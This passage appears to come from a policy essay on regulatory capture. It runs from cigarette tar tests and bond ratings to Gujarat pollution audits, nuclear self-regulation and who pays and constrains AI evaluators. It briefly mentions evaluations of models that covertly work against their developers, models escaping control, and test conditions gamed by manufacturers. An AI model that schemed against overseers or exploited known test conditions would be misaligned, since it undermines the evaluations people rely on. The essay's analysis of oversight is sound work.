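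The appeal tribunal sent further questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on 21 April 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that people must have free access to standards that EU law makes compulsory, and that the EU must pay for it. But because the foundation had had access to the ISO standards, it could not rely on any other method. The Dutch tribunal then annulled the Rotterdam ruling. Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that this decision is final.

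The judges had a sound reason to insist on one method, which Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* summarises as the need for everyone to use the same test. If each national court chose its own, the same cigarette could be legal in Belgium and illegal in the Netherlands. But the shared method need not be the ISO one, and the Commission has the power to adapt the method to scientific progress, as Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on the foundation's website TabakNee, says that the NVWA and the health ministry agree in principle that the present method is inadequate. TabakNee expects the next attempt to change it when the EU revises its tobacco law.

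Even under the ISO method, the Dutch authority (NVWA) did not apply the limit strictly. DutchNews' *Four in 10 cigarettes break rules on tar and nicotine* (2019) reports that some cigarettes contained almost 30% more tar than the law allowed. The NVWA fined nobody, citing its margin of error of 20% for tar and nicotine and 25% for carbon monoxide. That margin raises the tar limit to 12 mg in practice, but cigarettes almost 30% over the legal limit should have exceeded even that.

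### An open allowance and a hidden one

| | Diesel cars | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the law | 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per km | 10 mg of tar |
| How it became weaker | The Commission multiplied it by 2.1, then 1.5 | Filter holes dilute the smoke in the test |
| Who made the decision | The Commission and national governments, after industry lobbying | An ISO committee made up mostly of industry representatives; EU legislators then adopted its method |
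| What an outsider needs to detect it | The regulation and a calculator | A laboratory |
| Result in court | Annulled, then restored because the cities had no standing | ISO method upheld |

The conformity factor weakened the legal limit more openly than the ventilation holes did. The Commission published the factor, gave a reason for it and announced when it would fall, so politicians, journalists and judges could argue about its size. The ventilation holes remained lawful under a limit that looked strict, and tobacco companies could advertise the low readings as a feature of the product.

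In one respect the tobacco companies had the better legal case. The General Court read the car regulation as requiring 80 mg/km in real driving, so the factor conflicted with the law it was supposed to implement. The tobacco law explicitly tied the 10 mg limit to the ISO method, so legislators had chosen the test along with the number, whether or not they understood how much the test mattered. If a court had switched to the intense method and kept the 10 mg figure, it would have made the limit two to three times as strict and almost every filter cigarette illegal, which legislators had never voted for.

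A fixed limit therefore guarantees a minimum standard only if the tested company has no control over the test. The same applies to the choice of software for testing an AI model. The test also shouldn't be unchanging or fully predictable, because Volkswagen's software and the holes in cigarette filters both exploited test conditions that the manufacturer knew exactly. An outside body has to be able to revise the test, and when it does, it must adjust the number to keep the limit equally strict.

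When a test method changes, a regulator can keep the limit equally strict by testing the same products with both the old and new methods. The harmonised ISO method reduced Marlboro's tar reading from 15.5 to 14.5 mg. A regulator with both figures could have lowered the limit from 15 mg to about 14. Marlboro would still have been over the limit, and Philip Morris would have had to change the cigarette.

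## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited: bond ratings, Gujarat factories and AI evaluators

A regulator can set both the limit and the test and still lose control of the standard if the audited company chooses its auditor. Suppose the legal limit on a product's risk is 100, and three licensed auditors estimate that risk from incomplete evidence. Auditor A resolves doubts against the client and fails anything above 100. Auditor B is slightly more lenient and in practice fails products above 110, and auditor C fails them above 120. A company whose product has a risk of 115 will hire C. Once every company can do the same, the effective limit is 120, although the legal limit is still 100. A and B lose clients until they become as lenient as C or leave the market.

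In this route to a captured threshold, the company influences the auditor's finding. An auditor who wants to be hired again can work out what the client would like, so the company doesn't have to offer a bribe or even ask for a lenient result. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that people may call a hired consultant a "third party" although the payment arrangement makes it doubtful that the consultant provides external oversight at all. They argue that an audit scheme's independence depends on who selects and pays the auditor, and warn that much early AI policy concentrated on audits that companies would commission and control.

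### How bond issuers shopped for ratings

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the highest grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans and sold investors slices of the payments. Investors in the safest slice were paid first, so that slice could earn a AAA rating even if many of the underlying loans were risky. A bigger AAA slice made the whole bundle worth more to the bank, because many investors preferred highly rated bonds or could buy only those.

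The bank that issued the bonds also paid for the rating. If an employee at one rating agency doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant agency, as the policy analyst Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models this market. An issuer with a good or bad investment approaches an agency, which learns something about the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it. If the issuer declines, it can keep the rating private and try another agency. Sophisticated investors consider that a published rating may be inflated, but trusting investors take it at face value. If a highly rated investment fails and exposes the agency as dishonest, the agency loses future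 business.

In simplified form, an agency gains by inflating a rating when

fee > chance of exposure × future profits lost

A rating agency might earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating but lose $20 million in future profits if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, when few borrowers default, the chance might fall to 3%. The expected loss is then $0.6 million, so the agency does better by inflating the rating. Trusting investors strengthen this incentive because they pay more for a highly rated bond, which lets the issuer pay a larger fee.

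In the model, competition between agencies can hurt investors even if every agency is honest, because each additional agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Suppose an honest agency mistakenly rates a bad bond AAA 20% of the time, and different agencies make their mistakes independently. An issuer who can ask three agencies and publish only the best rating gets an AAA for a bad bond 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Each agency's own error rate is still 20%, so an inspector who examined the agencies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

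John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang looked directly for inflated ratings in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They studied collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt sold in slices, and compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own main model supported. The agency frequently rated a larger share AAA than its model supported. On a hypothetical $500 million deal, raising the AAA share from 65% to 75% would give another $50 million of debt the top rating.

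The deals that looked worst in the model tended to receive the largest upward adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Analysts can have good reasons to depart from a model, which never includes everything they know. But if better information had driven these adjustments, the deals with larger ones should have had milder downgrades, or at least no worse ones. Fear of losing clients would explain the adjustments well, though the study does not prove that it caused them.

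### What the American reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would need a particular grade to satisfy the law. It also created an office in the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year, and strengthened the rules on their internal controls. Under a separate SEC rule, the issuer of a bundled bond must offer other agencies the same information it gives the one it hires, and they can then publish unsolicited ratings. These could embarrass the hired agency if its own rating was too generous.

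Issuers still generally choose and pay the rating agency. Congress considered creating a board to assign agencies to bundled bonds, but instead told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not create the board. The reforms therefore raised the chance of exposure in the inequality above but did not change the fee.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most informative test of an alternative comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor recognised by the state regulator, and the auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported the results to the regulator.

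Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half the plants for a new kind of audit and left the others under the old system.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
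|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Repeat measurements | None as part of the audit | Independent engineers remeasured a random sample |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The researchers also took measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers found that 59% did. At least 52% of the plants therefore broke the limit but were reported as compliant.

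The false readings bunched just below the limit, where they kept plants out of trouble and looked more believable than readings close to zero. Auditors who made up readings also saved the cost of measuring.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the experimental plants, so the improvement came from changing the terms of the job rather than from finding more honest people.

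Emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations across air and water pollutants, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it received accurate reports. Both groups of plants had the same official limits, but the old system had in effect held plants to a weaker standard, and better auditing partly corrected this.

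The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements, because all four began together at the same plants and no group received only one of them. A government that pooled the fees but let plants keep choosing their auditors could not assume it would get the same result. The reward for accuracy came later, but every experimental auditor became eligible for it, so other differences between the two years could explain any change that followed.

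### Who pays the evaluators of AI

AI evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, and several of the best known refuse fees from the companies they examine. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their models. It took no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's recent funding makes it easier to refuse developers' fees. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the preceding six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

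Transluce, another nonprofit, began a six-week assessment inside OpenAI in early December under similar terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff accept payment for the work, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

Other arrangements are closer to the bond market's. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the hope of another fee next year can still influence an evaluator.

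Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who work inside the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that the press releases about the evaluators did not address the potential conflict. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if it reported a harsh finding. Anthropic said in its announcement that the work was too urgent to wait for a better way of funding it, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

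An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the company for access. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a building with some employees of AI developers, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard quoted by NPR, says such ties are hard to avoid because the people with the necessary expertise have usually met during their careers.

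In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quotes evaluators as telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access. Her account is second-hand and does not identify a finding that anyone softened. METR's record is some evidence against the worst interpretation, that evaluators withhold criticism to keep access. It publicly disputed Anthropic's finding on automated research and helped to reveal the scale of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI later invited it back. But a well-funded and famous evaluator can risk offending a developer more easily than a new one that needs its first contract.

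### Time to test and permission to publish

A developer can weaken an evaluation by giving evaluators too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

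A short test usually favours the developer when the threshold concerns a dangerous ability. Evaluators need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out the most a model can do, so a short test is more likely to miss an ability than to find one the model lacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants a law that would require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

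The contract also determines what the public learns. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated outputs from unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential. An assessor bound by these clauses could not reveal a finding about an unreleased model without permission, or tell readers which clause prevented it. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but nothing in the excerpts stopped it from refusing approval for other reasons. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the clauses, which let outsiders see the problem.

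OpenAI set out more of its expectations for assessors in September 2026, in four areas and seven principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these expectations include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. For a security flaw, the delay protects the public because criminals could otherwise read about the flaw before it is fixed. The purpose of a delay is less obvious when an assessor finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and it could allow the model to be released before the finding is published.

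### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, a public dispute began over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

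Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing any. All three warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues, and they urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. Balesni and Korbak feared that the company would use the episode as an excuse to pull back from METR.

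OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They agreed with the letter that being able to monitor models is important, and said that many of their researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI did not want to discuss the details of an employment matter publicly.

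Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers say it never gave them specifics, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, if other employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, it is safer for them to have fewer.

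### What the contracts of November settled

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups. They included METR, which Balesni and Korbak had feared the company would cut off.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It may speak only with employees OpenAI has authorised |
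| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow Apollo to tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the Safety and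 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. These rights make it much harder for OpenAI to present a restricted assessment as a full one, though they don't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

OpenAI also chooses which employees may speak with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Authorised employees now know that they are allowed to talk, which removes some of the uncertainty after the dismissals, but an employee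 still cannot tell Apollo anything awkward without OpenAI knowing who is talking.

The access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

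Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the evaluators' staff. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI can screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for checking anyone who will handle unreleased models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data might be unfavourable.

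The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter more than the staff checks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If it found the same problem there, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

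Apollo's six evaluators have four months to investigate. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would be honest, but a company could still advertise that it had been independently assessed. Goodfire's independence is a separate question. Mowshowitz relays The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

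### Would a licensed market do better?

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations. The government would set outcome-based safety standards, and the verifiers would compete to find the best ways of checking whether developers meet them. A developer that joined the scheme and obtained a certificate would receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require such verifiers for the largest developers.

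Scholl argues that this market would reward the wrong qualities. Since the developer chooses the verifier, a verifier that does more than the government's minimum takes up its clients' time and money without benefiting them. The verifiers that meet the minimum most quickly and cheaply would survive. He points out that the rating agencies had government certification too. Their penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival, whereas an agency that had refused to take part in the boom would have lost its market share immediately.

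He also does not expect customers to correct the problem. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because their own property could burn. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it, so some buyers might see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, shares part of this worry. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. He regards licensing as the remedy, because a verifier that could lose its licence has a reason to refuse a client. His scheme also partly addresses the complaint about minimum effort. If the government's standard is high enough, a verifier that enforces exactly that standard at the lowest cost does what the public needs.

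That answer is strongest where the standard leaves little to judgement. Two verifiers checking whether a developer keeps its models on an isolated network will probably agree, so they can compete only on price and speed. If they have to decide whether a model's risk of escaping control is acceptable, they can reach different conclusions in good faith, and developers will learn which of them is easier to satisfy. Most of the important questions about frontier AI still require this kind of judgement.

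Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing the easier verifier, but Scholl says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigned auditors can still have an incentive to do good work, because in its second year they could earn more by being accurate. The researchers could check that accuracy by sending an engineer back to measure the same chimney. Nobody has an equally reliable second measurement of whether an AI model will escape control, so a reward for accuracy would be hard to calculate.

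The licensing proposal depends on the government discovering a lenient verifier soon enough. Gujarat's auditors were recognised by the state while they reported false readings, and repeat measurements exposed them without an accident having to happen first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence after a failure. That could still deter other verifiers if the failure was minor, but it would come too late if the failure was catastrophic.

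## When industry influence on a standard is capture and when it is not

The factories in Gujarat got false reports by choosing and paying their own auditors. Other companies had different ways to influence the standard, and in some cases nobody has shown that they caused the change.

| Case | What moved | The industry's route | Who found out, and how | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Consequence | The company writes the policy | Any reader of the published versions | No |
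| Anthropic's finding on automated research, 2026 | Finding (disputed) | Control of information | METR, from the unredacted report | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, on other grounds |
| New York hiring audits | Scope | Lobbying and public comments | Nonprofits, by comparing drafts | No |
| EU code of practice | Scope | Extra workshops with the drafters | Critics, from the published drafts | No |
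| Bank risk models | Measure | Control of information | Economists, by comparing estimates with defaults and with other banks | Partly, by a floor that several countries delayed |
| Diesel cars | Value | Lobbying | Three cities, from the published regulation | Annulled in 2018, restored in 2022 |
| Cigarettes | Measure | Industry staff on the standards committee | Lawyers, through internal documents; a Dutch laboratory | No |
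| Bond ratings | Finding | Fees | Economists, by comparing ratings with an agency's own model | Partly; issuers still choose and pay |
| Gujarat factories | Finding | Fees | Researchers, by repeating the measurements | Largely, at the plants with experimental audits |

Critics could spot a change in a published text by comparing the old and new versions. A change in a measure or finding was harder to expose, because somebody had to repeat the measurement or obtain private records. None of the nine cases depends on a threat to leave the market, perhaps because companies make such threats in private.

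The table cannot show how often companies succeed in moving a threshold, because each case became known only after something went wrong or somebody alleged that it had. Researchers rarely study limits that survive years of lobbying, and they cannot study shifts that nobody notices. Selection also matters within a single case. New York refused most of what employers and software vendors asked for, so a table of all their requests would make the city look much firmer.

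### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss compare claims of capture to a murder inquiry. A bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder gives the police reason to suspect the son, but not enough to convict him. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his chapter of their book, Carpenter calls the standards of evidence in this field "rather low" because many studies show only that a decision matched the industry's wishes.

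To show capture under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, an accuser has to identify a public interest, show a repeated shift away from it, and trace that shift to "the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Another review, *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, notes that this is a high bar.

The public interest is often the hardest part to define. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works less well if the industry helped to write the statute. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business has no need to capture AI rules that it originated. Anthropic's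 pledge to pause falls outside the definition, because the company changed its own promise and no regulator was involved.

The cigarette test is the strongest case in the table. The public interest is clear enough, because the European tar limit of 1990 was meant to protect health. The harmonised test brought an unchanged Marlboro under the limit, which moved the rule away from that interest. Philip Morris acted to bring this about by working on harmonising the tests, and its manager's memo is good evidence of intent.

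Internal letters can still mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission, predicting that it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one interested observer expected. The Philip Morris memo is better evidence because it reports something that had already happened, with readings from before and after. The memo does not explain why European legislators kept the method when they lowered the limit to 10 mg, so the evidence of intent is weaker for the later laws.

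The EU code of practice is a weak case of capture. The AI Act explicitly protects fundamental rights, so dropping illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess plausibly moved the code away from the public interest. AI companies also had their own workshops with the drafters. Birhane and colleagues cite documents, obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, on how technology companies sidelined anti-discrimination concerns in EU rules. These documents make it more reasonable to suspect capture, but they don't establish that a company asked for this deletion or that the drafters made it for that reason. A written request from a company, followed by a matching edit, would make the case about as strong as the one about New York's hiring audits.

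### What interviews and news counts can show

Wei and colleagues looked at AI policy more widely, in 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Some experts worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation. Later state laws require developers to write frameworks of this kind, which suggests the worry was justified.

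Interviews can uncover influence that leaves no public record, such as what a lobbyist says at a private dinner, but they are much less useful for measuring its effect. A count of 15 out of 17 shows that many experts had agenda-setting in mind, but not that it changed any particular rule. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' side is missing.

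Birhane and colleagues counted mechanisms of capture in news articles, and their two samples show how much the choice of articles matters. They drew 25 articles from a pool that experts had collected because the articles dealt with capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits.

| | 25 articles from the experts' pool | 75 Reuters articles |
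|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting staff moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

Neither column gives the true rate of lobbying. Reuters may rarely mention lobbying in a short report on a summit, and experts who collect articles about capture will find more lobbying in them.

The study's categories also go well beyond changes to a standard, and include exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair treatment. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common category was evasion of existing law, including copyright and privacy law. Breaking a copyright law is not capture, at least under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Investigators can use the taxonomy as a checklist, looking for evidence of each mechanism in a particular case. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their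 method cannot support that conclusion by itself because, as they say, it does not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Industry influence isn't always harmful, and regulators often need it. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable because companies can supply technical knowledge that officials lack. But the same person often provides both help and advocacy. A former congressional staffer told the researchers about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company.

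The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known example used to argue for giving an industry a larger role. American nuclear utilities founded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its staff and experienced people from other utilities inspect every US reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Each year INPO also gathers the utilities' chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

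Industry experts help develop INPO's standards, but INPO makes the final decision. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Pressure from INPO can lead to a plant shutdown, and its ratings affect what insurers charge. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews, treats INPO as a success for self-regulation.

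The most common explanation, which the title refers to, is that a serious accident at one plant would harm every utility, so each has a reason to care how the others operate. A text hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives this shared exposure as the motive for supporting INPO. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, adds that utilities also have a financial reason, because under the federal Price-Anderson Act the plants in effect insure one another against accidents.

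INPO also works alongside a public regulator, the NRC. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry had not set it up to replace the NRC. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and fines companies that break its rules. INPO asks for more than this legal minimum, so a lenient INPO would not lower that minimum. After the BP oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

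It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, INPO keeps its reports confidential, and much of the praise comes from people in the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Engineering Inspections* (2017), a letter to the regulator, calls independent oversight the public's "best and most reliable protection". The group has also opposed replacing NRC inspections with self-assessment by the utilities.

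James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed some special features of the nuclear industry in slides for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. One accident had transformed the whole industry. Utilities served separate regions and competed little, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from one another.

AI developers share some of the exposure, since an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and guard the details of their training, so an engineer from Google could hardly inspect OpenAI as freely as one utility's engineer inspects another's reactor. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also lack a federal regulator like the NRC behind it. INPO's record is therefore a good argument for letting an industry body demand more than the law does, but a much weaker one for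 letting such a body decide the minimum.

### Strict rules that rivals cannot afford

So far the companies have mostly wanted looser standards, but an established company can also gain from a strict standard if its rivals cannot afford to comply. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. It argues that audits could also keep out new companies, because they have a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily but a startup cannot.

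A company can gain this advantage without inventing a harsh rule. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how large technology companies promote their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with fewer resources or differently designed systems will struggle to match them. If such a practice becomes law, the company that promoted it already complies.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a 1 December article sympathetic to Sacks, collects his earlier statements. In October 2025 he said the company had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked the proposed standards body, which he attributed to both Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, as a "DMV for AI", referring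 to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that China would win the race, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

Sacks returned to the subject on 13 September, a day after Amodei called for developers to slow down together while outside evaluators watched. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", or that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

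His point about permission is good for a single company but weaker for two competitors, because each would want to know that the other was slowing down too. Sacks himself suggested that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Amodei said this was why he wanted the government to mediate or at least enable the discussions. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Sam Altman also defended coordination, saying it would give the industry enough time to develop AI safely.

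Whether the predicted queue forms depends on how the review is designed. Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days, and OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. METR has disclosed close ties to AI developers, which supports part of Sacks's complaint, but it has also publicly disputed one of Anthropic's most important findings.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, also made a cartel charge on the same day as Sacks, in the Cohere blog post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepted that AI needs rules and asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he thought the solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. So Gomez wanted governments to lead, whereas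 Sacks feared a new government agency.

Gomez also has a commercial interest. Three days after his post, Cohere announced a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha to rival OpenAI and Anthropic (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Wei and colleagues warn that companies' accusations of capture sometimes serve the accuser. An accuser with a commercial interest can still be right, as Philip Morris was about Barclay cigarettes. Gomez's later conduct fits his stated view. In November, Cohere joined Anthropic, OpenAI and several governments in a declaration committing them to common technical standards (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

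There is little general evidence that AI companies seek strict rules to block rivals. Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and most feared rules that were too weak. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run already costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business and so had little market to protect, but that reason has become much weaker since early 2024. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers.

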